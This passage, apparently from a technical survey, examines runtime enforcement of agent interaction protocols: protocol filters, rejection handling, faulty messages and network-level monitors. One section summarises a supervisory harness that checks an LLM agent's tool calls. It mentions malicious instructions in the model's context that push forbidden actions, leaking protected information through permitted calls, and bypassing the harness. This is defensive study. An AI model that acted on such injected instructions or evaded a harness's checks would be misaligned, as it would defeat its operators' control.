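The default input is necessary because a program may be waiting for the message that the monitor blocks. But its effects can spread beyond that program. For example, one faulty server in the paper needs an extra input at startup before it answers anything. The monitor lets the client's request in, blocks a second one, and supplies a default value in its place. The server then answers the default value, so the client receives a reply to a request it never made.

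With these operations, a monitor that only disables actions can enforce every sHML formula in a normal form where at most one part of each "and" applies to any given action. The formula for Bob already has this form. Aceto and colleagues also prove that their procedure produces a monitor that changes as few actions as any disabling monitor that meets their standards.

A protocol filter avoids most of the difficulty with inputs because BSPL restricts only sending. It also doesn't need default inputs because, as Chopra and colleagues explain in the toolsuite paper, a Kiko programmer never writes code that waits for one particular message. When Kiko's filter discards a contradictory incoming message, this corresponds to "accept the input, but withhold it" in the table, since the sender's history still shows the message as sent.

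### What kind of enforcer a filter is

Some programs cannot tolerate a missing output. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) deals with control software that reads its inputs and computes its outputs in a continuous series of steps. An enforcer for such software must output exactly one event for each event it receives, so it may not halt the software or delay or drop an event. Instead, it replaces an invalid event with a valid one.

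| Enforcer | Response to an invalid output | What happens to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Security automaton | Blocks it | Stops |
| Edit automaton | Suppresses it or inserts other actions | Continues |
| Disabling monitor | Suppresses it | Continues without notice |
| Synchronous enforcer | Replaces it with a valid output | Continues |
| Protocol filter | Discards it | Continues and receives an exception |

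In these terms, a protocol filter is a disabling enforcer for outputs that also reports each refusal. The report matters because, in Aceto and colleagues' model, a program whose action is suppressed continues as though the action had succeeded. If the filter silently dropped an invalid RFQ, Bob's reasoner could wait for a quote that Sally had no reason to send.

Enforcers that only block are easy to combine. Schneider shows that mechanisms used together enforce all of their policies. Bob's principal could therefore add a component that blocks any Buy above 20, without changing the protocol filter. Neither component could undo the other's blocking, because neither sends messages of its own.

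### A filter cannot make a buyer pay

The longer purchase protocol in Chopra and colleagues' 2020 paper includes delivery and payment. After Sally's offer, Bob sends Accept or Reject. If he accepts, the remaining messages are Deliver and Payment. Sally must know the ID, the item and Bob's address to send Deliver, which sets a parameter called `dropOff`. Bob must know the ID, the price and `dropOff` to send Payment, which sets `OK`.

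Bob learns the price from the offer and `dropOff` from the delivery. If his reasoner tries to pay before Sally has made an offer, or before she has delivered, the filter blocks the payment. Once the delivery message arrives, the filter allows the payment, but Bob's reasoner may never request it. Sally would then go unpaid even though every message Bob has sent is correct.

Her claim to payment comes from a commitment, a promise from one agent to another whose status depends on the messages they exchange. Chopra and colleagues write this one in a language called Cupid:

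| Status | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Bob sends Accept | none |
| Detached (Bob now owes payment) | Sally sends Deliver | within three days of Accept |
| Discharged | Bob sends Payment | within three days of Deliver |

Their architecture has a separate component for commitments, the meaning computer, which derives each commitment's status from the messages in the agent's history. It can establish that Bob has missed a deadline, but only afterwards. The protocol has no deadlines, so the filter allows a payment on the fifth day just as it would on the first. Blocking late payments would be easy, but it would leave Sally worse off.

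"Bob eventually pays" is not a safety property, for the same reason as "Bob eventually answers". "Bob pays within three days of delivery" is a safety property, because the violation is definite when the third day ends, but blocking messages can't enforce it. Schneider discusses a similar rule, that nobody should wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The mechanism can stop the program, but it can't stop time from passing. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, halting the program would stop the count, and the mechanism could enforce the rule. That version wouldn't help Sally, because a halted agent doesn't pay.

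Blocking can pressure an agent to act but cannot force it to. In another of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, a service provider may do nothing except serve that customer. A security automaton can enforce this rule, which is a safety property, but the provider can still stop altogether. Similarly, a filter could block all of Bob's messages except Payment once Sally had delivered. Bob would then be unable to buy from anyone else or complain that the goods were faulty, and he still might not pay. Blocking can guarantee that Bob never breaks the commitment only if it prevents him from accepting any offer.

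### Why the filter does not send the payment itself

An enforcer that could insert messages could pay Sally on Bob's behalf. The filter has the information needed to do this, since the ID, the price and `dropOff` are in Bob's history and the protocol accepts any value for `OK`. But it cannot determine from the history whether Bob should pay. The bat may have arrived broken, or Bob's principal may be disputing the bill or short of money. Weighing these possibilities is the reasoner's job, and a filter that did so would be a second reasoner.

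Inserting most other messages would require the filter to decide even more. Sally's filter would have to set a price to insert a quote, and Bob's would have to choose a delivery address to insert an acceptance. Replacing messages raises the same problem. When several corrections would satisfy the rule, Pinisetty and colleagues' enforcer picks one at random. In Purchase, a filter that edits messages could turn Bob's invalid order for a ball under ID 1 into a valid order for the bat, and Bob would have bought something his reasoner did not order. Such a substitution may be justified in control software, which has to produce some output at every step, but a purchasing agent can wait.

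It is less intrusive to insert a message that the reasoner has already requested, as in the example of the delivery notice and the replacement order, because the reasoner has chosen the content and the enforcer changes only the timing. But Sally's reasoner may no longer choose to send the notice by the time it goes out.

A principal who wants automatic payments can program the reasoner to make them. Kiko lets developers define their own events, so a decision maker could run once a day and pay every bill that is due. Christie and colleagues also suggest extending Kiko so that the filter presents the discharge of a commitment as a form, alongside the messages the agent may send. Bob's reasoner could then complete the form for the overdue payment or leave it blank.

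## What the agent does after a rejection

Suppose Bob's reasoner asks to buy a ball under ID 1, but the RFQ and Quote with that ID are both for a bat. The filter rejects the message, so it isn't sent and Bob's history doesn't change. Whether the purchase still goes through depends on the reasoner and on how much information the filter gives it about the failure.

### What the reasoner learns

When the filter that Chopra, Christie and Singh (2020) describe rejects a request, it immediately returns an exception to the reasoner, which can then correct the item and try again.

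A Kiko reasoner cannot catch an exception at the point where it made the mistake, because the adapter collects and checks the completed messages only after the decision maker has filled in its forms and returned. In Christie and colleagues' design, the adapter discards a failed attempt as a whole. Unless the programmer chooses another trigger, a decision maker runs whenever the agent sends or receives a message. A discarded attempt doesn't count as either, so Bob's faulty decision maker won't run again until the agent sends or receives some other message. It will then receive the same forms and probably make the same mistake. A more careful decision maker could infer that the Buy was never sent if the Buy form it completed last time is still available.

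Peach is a programming model for protocols written in Langshaw, where agents perform actions such as Quote and Accept. The adapter carries these out through messages or a shared store. *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) distinguishes two ways an attempt can fail. The reasoner asks the adapter which actions are feasible, completes some of them and attempts them as a set. If the set would break the protocol, or gives one attribute two different values, the adapter immediately throws an `IllegalAttempt` exception. Otherwise the actions become pending, and the adapter later reports whether each one succeeded. *Strabo* (Christie and colleagues) explains that in the current software the reasoner receives a promise, an object standing for a result that is not yet available. The promise resolves if the action succeeds and rejects if it fails.

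A legal action can fail because of what another agent does at the same time. In the Peach paper's version of Purchase, the buyer and the seller can both set the price, but the seller has priority. If the buyer attempts an Accept with its own price while the seller attempts a Quote, the Quote succeeds and the Accept fails. The buyer can find out why by asking for the feasible actions again, because the Accept now comes with the seller's price filled in.

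Two attempts can also block each other when each agent has priority over a different attribute. Both attempts then fail and the shared state does not change, so neither reasoner has anything new to work with when it is asked again. If both agents retry at the same moment, their attempts will collide again.

*Argus* (Christie, Singh and Chopra) adds protocol checks to belief-desire-intention agents. Programmers specify such an agent's beliefs about the world, its goals, and its plans for reaching them. An intention is a plan that the agent has begun to carry out. Argus extends Jason, a language for writing these agents. When a plan uses the command `.emit` to send a message, an adapter checks the message against the agent's history. If the message passes, the adapter records it as a belief and sends it, and the plan continues. The formal semantics has one rule for sending and one for receiving,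 and neither covers a refused message.

Argus makes it easy for the reasoner to investigate a rejection. The agent's history consists of beliefs that its plans can read but not change, so a plan can look up whether Bob has already rejected the quote for ID 1. These beliefs are separate from Bob's private ones, so his own estimate of a fair price, for instance, does not count as a known price in the protocol.

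### What a useful exception would contain

To refuse a message, the filter has to find a reason in the history or in the request itself. It could therefore return the failed condition, the parameter concerned and any conflicting message at little extra cost. For the conditions in Kiko's send-check, a useful exception would contain the following:

| Failed condition | Example | Details to return | Could the same request succeed later? |
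|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Buy for a ball under ID 1 | `item`, and the RFQ for a bat | No, the item has to change |
| Out-compatible | Reject after a Buy | `done`, and the Buy | No |
| Nil-compatible | Buy after a Rescind | `rescinded`, and the Rescind | No |
| Derived | Buy before the Quote arrives | `price`, which has no source yet | Yes, if a Quote brings that price |
| Compatible within the set | Buy and Reject together | `done`, and both messages | No, the reasoner has to drop one |

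The last column follows from the rule that bindings never change. A message that conflicts with a recorded one will therefore always be rejected, but a message rejected for missing information may pass once that information arrives. A reasoner that cannot tell these cases apart may retry the first kind forever or give up on the second too early.

LoST, Singh's design from 2011, comes closest to this because it has a different exception for each kind of parameter. The later designs are less specific:

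| Design | What the reasoner receives | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 architecture | An exception | Correct the message and ask again |
| Kiko | No report in the formal rules, but the form stays available | Try again at the next decision |
| Peach | `IllegalAttempt` at once, or a failed outcome later | Ask for the feasible actions again |
| Argus | Not specified in the formal rules | Look through the history, which is part of its beliefs |

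None of these responses includes the conflicting message. Designers of these systems have put more effort into preventing invalid requests than into explaining refusals.

### Filling in forms instead of writing messages

Most of the mistakes in the first table happen because the reasoner writes the whole message. The filter has the ID, item and price in its records, so it can fill these in and leave only the new values to the reasoner.

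Günay and Chopra introduced this idea in Stellar. A Stellar programmer writes a handler for each type of incoming message. When a Quote arrives, the buyer's handler requests an enabled Accept with the same ID from the adapter. The adapter returns one with its *in* parameters filled in, so the handler cannot change the item or set a different price. The handler supplies the remaining value by calling `send`, which throws an exception if a required value is missing.

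Stellar's adapter finds enabled messages by querying the database that holds the agent's history. For each message, it selects the enactments in which every *in* parameter has a value, then removes those in which any *out* or *nil* parameter has one. The agent may send the message in the remaining enactments.

In an example from Günay and Chopra, a faulty handler sends an Accept and then tries to send a Reject for the same quote. Stellar's adapter finds no enabled Reject after the Accept and returns `null`, so the handler skips that step and the agent still complies with the protocol. Which message is sent therefore depends on which one the programmer put first in the code. With the same bug, Kiko would stop both messages because it checks them as a set.

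A `null` can also be ambiguous. The sample buyer asks for an enabled Accept with a price below 50 and takes `null` to mean that the item is too expensive, but it would also get `null` if it had already answered the quote.

In Kiko, the adapter supplies the forms without waiting for a request. This helps when a decision needs information from several messages. For example, a shipper may need an address from the buyer and an item from the seller, and the two messages can arrive in either order. In Stellar, the programmer writes a handler for each message, and both handlers have to check whether the delivery form is available yet. In Kiko, the programmer writes one decision maker, which completes the form once it is available.

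A decision maker can also compare forms from different enactments and protocols. To buy from the cheapest of several sellers, Bob's program completes the available Buy form with the lowest price.

The seller's program can keep working even if the way the buyer pays changes. Suppose Sally, the seller, may deliver once she knows a parameter called `payment`, which the buyer's message normally provides. If the designer adds a bank transfer that provides `payment` instead, Sally's delivery form appears when the transfer arrives. Her decision maker stays the same because it doesn't depend on which message provides `payment`.

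### How Kiko updates the forms

When the agent sends or receives a message, Kiko's adapter recomputes forms only for the enactments that the message affects. The algorithm takes a message type *m* and the newly observed message *o*:

```
forms = empty set
for each enactment c that matches the keys of o:
    if no "out" parameter of m has a value in c
    and no "nil" parameter of m has a value in c
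    and every "in" parameter of m has a value in c:
        create a form for m
        copy the "in" values from c into the form
        copy the system identifier from o into the form
        add the form to forms
return forms
```

These tests cover the same ground as the send-check, but the adapter applies them before the reasoner makes its decision.

The extended version of Purchase, in which Sally can rescind a quote, shows how a form can disappear. The table shows Bob's forms for ID 1, with a blank for the value he still has to supply:

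| Event | Parameters Bob knows | Bob's forms for ID 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob sends RFQ | ID, item | none |
| Quote arrives | ID, item, price | Buy(1, bat, 5, __) and Reject(1, 5, __) |
| Rescind arrives | ID, item, price, rescinded | Reject(1, 5, __) |

When the Rescind arrives, the adapter runs the algorithm for Buy again. The *in* parameters still have values, but `rescinded`, a *nil* parameter of Buy, now has one too, so the algorithm returns no Buy form. `rescinded` is not a parameter of Reject, so the Reject form remains, and Bob can use it to complete the enactment.

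If the Rescind arrives before the Quote, it carries the price. Bob then gets a Reject form immediately and never gets a Buy form, even after the Quote arrives. The decision maker needs no code to handle either case. Christie and colleagues point out that this also avoids wasted work, such as asking a manager to approve a purchase that Bob can no longer make.

Argus achieves something similar by generating parts of the program in advance. Its code generator works out which messages must arrive before the agent can send a given one, and writes a plan for the arrival of each required message. In the paper's main example, a teaching assistant needs a student's answer and the professor's marking instructions before it can send a grade. One plan starts when the answer arrives and checks for the instructions, and another starts when the instructions arrive and checks for the answer. Grading starts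 when the second of the two messages arrives. The generator also adds conditions that stop a plan from trying to send a message that an earlier one rules out. For Bob, these conditions would stop a Buy after a Reject or a Rescind.

Peach inherits enabled forms from Kiko and adapts them to actions whose outcome is uncertain. While an action is pending, the adapter withholds any action that conflicts with it or needs information from it. If Bob has attempted an Accept, for example, he cannot attempt a Reject until he learns whether the Accept succeeded.

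### Errors that forms do not prevent

Each form is valid on its own, but a Kiko decision maker can still complete two forms that exclude each other, or reuse an old ID in a blank RFQ. Stellar prevents ID reuse by generating the key itself.

Forms can go out of date as well. Kiko's single-step decisions prevent this, but a Peach reasoner requests feasible actions and attempts them in separate calls. If the state changes between those calls, a feasible action may become illegal, and `IllegalAttempt` signals that the programmer needs to fetch a new list.

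An incomplete form causes a failure that is harder to notice in Kiko, because the adapter sends only the forms that the decision maker has completed. If a bug leaves the item out of an RFQ, the adapter doesn't send the RFQ, just as if Bob had decided not to ask for a quote.

Finally, the reasoner may complete the wrong form. Bob can buy a bat he does not want, or pay far more than it is worth, without receiving a rejection.

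### The cost of trying again

An agent driven by a language model often writes its own requests. If a component refuses one, the model receives an error and may propose something else, and each new proposal requires another call to the model. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses supervisory control theory to analyse this overhead. Its supervisor checks tool calls, such as a request to deploy software, rather than messages under an interaction protocol, but in both cases the agent must decide what to do after a refusal.

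They represent the state of the task as a Petri net. A Petri net has places that hold marks, and transitions that remove marks from some places and add them to others. A transition can occur only if the marks it needs are present. In a software release, a human approval might add one mark to a place called "approved", and a deployment might remove it. If the place starts empty, then at every point

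marks in "approved" = approvals so far − deployments so far ≥ 0

Each deployment therefore needs its own approval. A simple "approved" flag would not guarantee this, because the agent could use the same flag again.

The harness, the software between the model and its tools, executes a proposed call only if the call corresponds to a known transition, its arguments are acceptable, the net has the necessary marks, and the supervisor permits the transition. The supervisor accounts for future events it cannot prevent, such as tool results, human decisions and incidents. Gu and Zhu first compute the maximally permissive supervisor, which blocks transitions only when necessary to keep the task safe and able to finish.

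Their safety proof carries over from the net to the real system under four assumptions:

- **Initial correspondence:** the net starts in a state that matches the system. It must not begin with an approval that nobody gave.
- **Step simulation:** each change in the system has the right counterpart in the net. The interface must not treat the deletion of a live database as the deletion of a test copy.
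- **Safety reflection:** every state that the net classes as allowed is safe in reality. If a leaked password is a danger, the designer has to forbid the states that represent a leak.
- **Complete mediation:** the agent cannot bypass the harness, and outside events always reach the net. An agent with direct access to the deployment service would break this assumption, and so would an incident that nobody reported.

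Gu and Zhu give a counterexample for each assumption to show that the proof needs all of them. They think errors are most likely in the interface that translates proposals into transitions.

### When the most permissive supervisor costs more

Safety does not determine how many calls the agent will waste, so Gu and Zhu define a replanning loop in which the agent keeps making proposals until the supervisor accepts one. A refusal leaves the state unchanged and uses one call. They measure a supervisor by the expected number of calls until the task ends.

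In their example, an agent at a starting point can go directly to its goal or enter a room. From the room, it can exit to the goal or cause a fault, which the supervisor must prevent. The agent proposes to enter the room with probability *a*, and once inside, it proposes the fault with probability *b*.

The most permissive supervisor lets the agent into the room, because the room itself is safe, and refuses only the fault. The agent's first call always succeeds. With probability *a* it then needs to get out of the room, which takes 1/(1 − *b*) calls on average. A stricter supervisor never lets the agent into the room, so the agent repeats its first decision until it chooses the direct route. The expected numbers of calls are:

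- Most permissive: 1 + *a*/(1 − *b*)
- Stricter: 1/(1 − *a*)

The permissive supervisor costs more whenever *b* is greater than *a*. The formulas give these results for three sets of values:

| *a* (enter the room) | *b* (cause the fault) | Most permissive | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 calls | 2 calls |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 51 calls | 2 calls |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 calls | 100 calls |

As *b* approaches 1, the number of calls needed under the most permissive supervisor grows without limit, while the stricter one still needs only two when *a* is 0.5. Gu and Zhu suggest that *b* could be high if a malicious instruction in the model's context keeps prompting it to take the forbidden action.

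If calls are limited, needing extra calls can make a task fail. With a limit of ten calls, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99, their formulas give about a 46% chance of running out of calls under the permissive supervisor and 0.1% under the stricter one.

Gu and Zhu show how to compute the best supervisor from an estimate of what the agent will propose. This supervisor refuses everything the most permissive one does, plus any action with a higher expected cost if accepted than if refused. Because it only adds refusals, a bad estimate cannot make it unsafe, but it can make it expensive. In the table's last row, an operator who wrongly estimated *a* as 0.5 and *b* as 0.99 would choose the stricter supervisor and pay for 100 calls instead of two.

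A protocol filter works with any reasoner and has no such estimate, so it cannot save calls in this way.

### The release agent

In Gu and Zhu's longer example, an agent prepares a software patch, runs tests and a security scan in either order, obtains approval and releases the patch. An incident can freeze all releases at any time. In one version, a release that has started goes live without any further step by the agent. No safe supervisor can allow a release in that version, because an incident might occur after the release starts. As with the faulty purchase protocol, changing the design works better than restricting it, in this case by adding a separate publishing step that the supervisor can refuse.

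The threshold of 43/60 concerns the order of the tests and the scan. Suppose that after the tests but before the scan, the agent has probability *h* of asking to start the release. The harness refuses because there is no approval yet, and the agent tries again. Making the agent run the scan first might be better, because it would then never reach the point where it makes these requests.

When the agent proposes the tests first, the supervisor can compare the calls that would follow. If it accepts, the agent needs 1/(1 − *h*) further calls on average to propose the scan. If it refuses, the agent needs 1/0.425 calls to propose the scan and then 1/0.85 to propose the tests, using the probabilities that Gu and Zhu chose for their example. Refusing is cheaper when

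1/(1 − *h*) > 1/0.425 + 1/0.85 = 60/17

which means that *h* is above 43/60, or about 72%. At *h* = 0.9, early release requests add about 4.4 expected refusals under the most permissive supervisor, but making the scan go first reduces this to about 1.2. If the agent is equally likely to make early requests after either check, fixing the order does not help.

These are mathematical results, not measurements of deployed models. They assume that the agent's probabilities depend only on the current state, so a refusal doesn't change them. A real model might learn from the error, repeat the same call every time or give up. In Gu and Zhu's only experiment, a script replaces the model. The harness prevents every unauthorised release, and the script completes every task after about 1.5 refusals of harmless but early requests. The script always moves on after a refusal, so its success is weak evidence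 about how a language model would respond.

The results on call counts also assume that the agent cannot see which actions the supervisor permits, whereas enabled forms show it those actions. If the agent in the room example chose only from a list of permitted actions, it would leave the room on its first call there, and the permissive supervisor would never require more than two calls. An agent following a malicious instruction might ignore the list, so the harness would still have to check its requests.

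Gu and Zhu hide the permitted actions both to keep their model simple and for security. An attacker who controls some of the model's input could learn protected information from what the supervisor allows, then leak it through a permitted call. Kiko's forms reveal less new information, because the adapter computes them from the protocol and from messages the agent has already sent or received.

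## When other agents send incorrect messages

Bob's filter can stop his mistakes but cannot control what other agents send him. In the 2020 architecture, Chopra and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that agents send only correct messages, "even when they are not equipped with a filter".

### What the assumption buys

Under this assumption, a filter can record whatever arrives without checking it. The argument also depends on reception correctness, the rule that receiving a message is correct whenever sending it was, and on two assumptions about the network:

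| Assumption | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Agents send only correct messages | Bob accepts an offer at a price Sally never named |
| The network delivers only messages that some agent sent | Sally receives an order that nobody placed |
| The network does not corrupt messages | Sally quotes 5 and Bob receives a quote of 3 |

If all three hold, reception correctness covers every message that arrives, and a history that starts correct stays correct, as long as the protocol has no faults such as two roles setting the same parameter.

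The network may still lose messages or deliver them out of order, but this can only leave a history incomplete, not wrong.

The network assumptions don't automatically hold on the open Internet, where anyone can send a UDP packet with a false sender address. Agents that deal with strangers therefore have to authenticate their messages. Authentication proves who sent a message, but not that the sender was allowed to send it.

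The filter's send-check accepts any value in an agent's history as a source for later messages. If a wrong price enters the history, the filter will let the agent pass it on.

### A bank that pays the wrong amount

Indirect Payment, the protocol in which a buyer tells a bank to pay the seller, shows how this can happen. Two of its messages in BSPL are:

```
Buyer -> Bank: Instruct[in ID key, in price, in decision, out instruction]
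Bank -> Seller: Transfer[in ID key, in price, in instruction, out OK]
```

Suppose Sally offers Bob a bat for 5 under ID 1. Sally and the bank both have filters, but Bob does not. His agent accepts the offer at 5, then tells the bank to pay 3. A filter would have blocked that instruction, because the only price in Bob's history is 5.

| Event | Bank's history for ID 1 | Sally's history for ID 1 |
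|---|---|---|
| Sally sends Offer (price 5) | empty | Offer |
| Sally receives Accept (price 5) | empty | Offer, Accept |
| Bank receives Instruct (price 3) | Instruct | Offer, Accept |
| Bank sends Transfer (price 3) | Instruct, Transfer | Offer, Accept |
| Transfer reaches Sally | Instruct, Transfer | conflict between 3 and 5 |

The bank did nothing wrong. It never received the offer, so its history contains no price other than 3, and its Transfer passes every part of the send-check. But the Transfer contradicts Sally's offer when it arrives.

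If Sally's filter recorded the Transfer anyway, her history would contain two prices, 3 and 5, for ID 1. The send-check compares each *in* value with every earlier message in the enactment, so it would reject either price. Sally could never again send a message under ID 1 that requires the price, such as a receipt. Chopra and colleagues call this a corrupted state from which the receiver cannot recover.

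If the filter refuses the Transfer, Sally's history stays correct but no longer agrees with the bank's, even though both agents have followed the protocol. The bank's history shows that the payment is complete at 3, while Sally's shows that Bob has accepted at 5 and nobody has paid.

Bob cannot repair the damage by sending a correct instruction under the same ID, because a payment of 5 would contradict the 3 in the bank's history. The bank also cannot send a second Transfer, because it already knows `OK`. Sally would have to make a new offer under a new ID, and the protocol has no message for returning the 3.

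### Discarding arrivals that conflict

Kiko's filter does not assume that arrivals are correct. Christie and colleagues define a receive-check with these conditions:

- The message is addressed to this agent.
- Its *in* values agree with the agent's history for that enactment.
- The history has no value yet for any of its *out* parameters.

If a message fails the check, the filter discards it. The Transfer with a price of 3 fails because price is one of its *in* parameters and Sally's history has a price of 5.

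The receive-check omits two conditions that apply to sending. An arriving value doesn't need a source in the receiver's history, because the sender may have learned it from another agent. The check also ignores *nil* parameters, so Sally's filter accepts a Buy that crossed with her Rescind in transit.

As printed, the condition on *out* parameters is too strict. If Sally's Rescind reaches Bob before her Quote, Bob learns the price from the Rescind. Because price is an *out* parameter of the Quote, the formula would then discard the Quote even if the two prices agree. Christie and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that the filter rejects only inconsistent messages. On that reading, it should reject an incoming message only if the message gives a known parameter a different value.

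Even with this correction, the check can detect only contradictions. The bank had nothing to compare with Bob's instruction, so its filter accepted the 3. The check also accepts whichever message arrives first, so a bank that has already recorded the wrong price will discard the correct one.

Sally's filter cannot determine who made the mistake either, because the conflicting message came from the bank even though the error was Bob's. Under Kiko's formal rules, a failed arrival neither changes the state nor triggers a notification, so neither the bank nor Sally's reasoner learns that the filter refused the payment. The bank can send the Transfer again, but Sally's filter will discard every copy.

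### Reminders and extra copies

Sally's reasoner cannot distinguish a discarded payment from one that never arrived. Mandrake, a programming model for BSPL agents, is designed to handle missing messages. Christie's 2022 dissertation, *Information-based Decentralized Systems*, defines a fault as a broken expectation, in which an agent does not get information it expected from another. This covers lost messages, crashed agents and agents that choose not to reply. A transport protocol such as TCP can resend lost data, but its acknowledgements show only that the data reached the other computer, not that the agent there has accepted or acted on it.

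Christie's main example is a patient who sends a complaint to a doctor. The doctor either reassures the patient or sends a prescription to a pharmacist, who fills it. Mandrake adds messages to the protocol for three ways of recovering:

- **Remind:** the patient repeats the complaint to the doctor.
- **Checkpoint:** the doctor sends the patient a copy of the prescription, which shows that the request has progressed.
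- **Continue:** the patient forwards that copy to the pharmacist, so the doctor doesn't have to repeat any work.

A designer marks the original message with an annotation such as `@remind`, and a tool generates a reminder message. The reminder has the original parameters as *in* parameters, plus a new key that distinguishes it from other reminders. The sender's filter therefore checks that a reminder repeats the original values. Each agent's programmer writes a policy for when to send reminders and when to stop.

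Christie tested two policies with 1,000 complaints per run and simulated message loss rates of 1%, 5% and 25%. In one policy, the patient kept reminding the doctor, and in the other, the patient contacted the pharmacist directly after receiving a copy of the prescription. Without a policy, many treatments would never finish. If every agent loses 25% of its messages, the chance that a complaint, a prescription and a filled prescription all arrive is 0.75³, or about 42%.

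Both policies recovered from lost messages in every condition. Patients with a copy of the prescription never sent more messages than those who only reminded the doctor, and the difference was largest when only the doctor's messages were unreliable. The counts exclude the extra copies the doctor sent. The tests ran on a laptop and simulated lost messages, not incorrect ones.

In the payment example, reminding the bank would not help Sally, because the bank could only repeat the Transfer of 3, which her filter would discard again.

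Extra copies are more promising, although Christie introduced them for lost messages. In Indirect Payment, the bank has only Bob's word for the price. A designer could have Sally send it an invoice, and require the invoice before any transfer:

```
Seller -> Bank: Invoice[in ID key, in price, out invoice]
Bank -> Seller: Transfer[in ID key, in price, in instruction,
                         in invoice, out OK]
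```

If the Invoice for 5 arrives first, the bank's filter discards Bob's instruction to pay 3, and Bob can still send a correct one. If Bob's instruction arrives first, the filter discards the Invoice instead. The bank then never learns `invoice`, so it cannot send the Transfer. The purchase gets stuck, but no money moves. This protection requires an extra message in every purchase, and Sally has to deal with the bank directly.

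### Filters that a third party runs

It would be better to stop the wrong instruction before it reaches the bank. A filter could do this using only Bob's own history. Bob's principal chose not to install one, but somebody else could run it.

Naftaly Minsky's work on law-governed interaction takes this approach to controlling messages. *Law-Governed Interaction* (Minsky and Ungureanu, 2000) describes systems that are hard to control because different organisations build and manage the parts with little knowledge of each other. *Decentralized Regulation of Distributed Systems* (Minsky, 2007) presents a general mechanism that can enforce many kinds of policy, including policies that depend on earlier events. The mechanism has no central controller, so it can serve large systems. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) proposes controlling all messages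 between a system's components, and between the components and the outside world, without any reference to the components' code.

Like a "law", a protocol filter works with any reasoner. They differ mainly in who is responsible for them. In the 2020 architecture the filter is part of the agent, whereas a "law" applies to every participant, including those that don't want a filter.

Electronic institutions apply the same idea to organised settings such as markets. The institution gives each agent a governor, which handles all messages between the two and forwards only those that comply with the rules. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes software that can run any institution from a formal specification of its rules, so developers don't have to write new enforcement code for each one.

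A governor keeps a copy of the institution's current state, which changes as other agents act. A BSPL filter needs only its own agent's history, so a third party could run filters for Bob, Sally and the bank without synchronising them. Bob's filter would find the offer of 5 in his history and block the instruction to pay 3.

However, the principals have to trust whoever runs the filters. To check Bob's messages, the operator needs a record of them, including those he exchanges with Sally's competitors. The operator could also block correct messages, and if its computers failed, Bob could not trade at all. A shop and its customers may accept a marketplace as the operator, but two competing companies might struggle to agree on one.

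### Switches that enforce a protocol

Network operators already carry the agents' messages, so they can also check them. *NEST* (Larsen, Scalas and colleagues, 2026) enforces protocols on programmable switches at the edge of the network, where the computers that run the agents cannot interfere. It is intended for settings such as a public cloud, whose customers may trust the provider but not one another.

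Like Neykova's monitors, NEST turns each participant's session type into a state machine and checks every message against the session's current state. It loads the machine into a switch as a table. The switch uses a header on each message to look the message up in the table, and drops it if no entry matches.

Messages from different senders can reach a switch in an unexpected order, and switches have too little memory to hold them until their turn, so NEST must accept or reject each message immediately. In its main example, a bookshop's information service requests reviews and book details from two other services. The session type specifies that the reviews arrive first, but the switch also accepts the details if they arrive before the reviews. It then excludes any branch of the protocol in which the early message could not occur. Under the same rules, a switch in front of Sally would accept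 a bank transfer that arrived before Bob's acceptance.

NEST rejects protocols that would need infinitely many states. For example, if a participant repeatedly receives one message from each of two senders, one sender could get any number of messages ahead of the other.

Larsen and colleagues prove that the monitors are sound, meaning that they never interfere with participants that follow the protocol. The theorem has two conditions:

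- **Output-live:** the intended receiver eventually processes every message that a participant sends.
- **Half-duplex:** any two participants take turns, so they never have messages to each other waiting at the same time.

Indirect Payment meets both conditions. The theorem does not cover Flexible Purchase, which is not half-duplex because the buyer's payment and the seller's shipment notice can cross. The proof also assumes that messages arrive instantly, are never lost or duplicated, and stay in order when they come from the same sender. For real networks, NEST adds rules for TCP that Larsen and colleagues tested but did not prove correct. They also did not prove that the monitors catch every incorrect message, and they suspect that no sound monitor could.

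The tests of NEST covered ten protocols with two to seven participants, including an auction, an online shop and a multiplayer game. The table shows how many packets the monitors accepted and rejected for the bookshop and a virtual private network (VPN). On the unreliable network, the computers dropped 1% of incoming packets, duplicated 1% of outgoing ones and delayed others by up to a tenth of a second.

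| Programs | Network | Bookshop: accepted | Bookshop: rejected | VPN: accepted | VPN: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | UDP | 800 | 0 | 1,950 | 0 |
| One faulty | UDP | 800 | 100 | 1,950 | 150 |
| Correct | TCP, reliable | 800 | 0 | 1,950 | 0 |
| One faulty | TCP, reliable | 100 | 935 | 1,125 | 175 |
| Correct | TCP, unreliable | 800 | 3 | 1,950 | 166 |
| One faulty | TCP, unreliable | 100 | 712 | 1,059 | 510 |

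The switches removed faulty UDP messages and let everything else through, but a single faulty message over TCP ended the whole session. TCP keeps resending a packet that gets no acknowledgement, and the switch might incorrectly treat a later copy of the faulty message as a harmless retransmission. NEST avoids this by closing the session, which also stops participants that sent no faulty messages.

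According to the paper's summary, the monitors rejected no packets from correct programs, but the counts for unreliable TCP include some rejections. Larsen and colleagues explain that monitors may drop packets that arrive out of order and wait for TCP to resend them. The number of accepted packets did not change, so the programs still completed their exchanges.

These tests used a software switch, so they do not show how fast NEST would run on real hardware. Larsen and colleagues expect little delay, because earlier work found that programmable switches maintain their speed under full load.

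NEST would not have stopped Bob's instruction to pay 3. Its table has no column for the price, so an instruction with the right label at the right time passes whatever the amount. To catch the error, the switch would need to store the contents of earlier messages and compare the instruction with them, and Bob could prevent this by encrypting the contents. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that NEST departs from the usual separation between networks and applications. NEST can check the order of messages for the agents, but they still have to check values themselves, much as one would expect from the end-to-end argument.

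### Messages that bypass the filter

Larsen and colleagues assume that all traffic between participants passes through monitored switches. If Bob's computer had a second connection, such as one through a mobile phone network, Bob could use it to avoid the check. Every kind of filter depends on complete mediation, the requirement that nothing bypasses the check.

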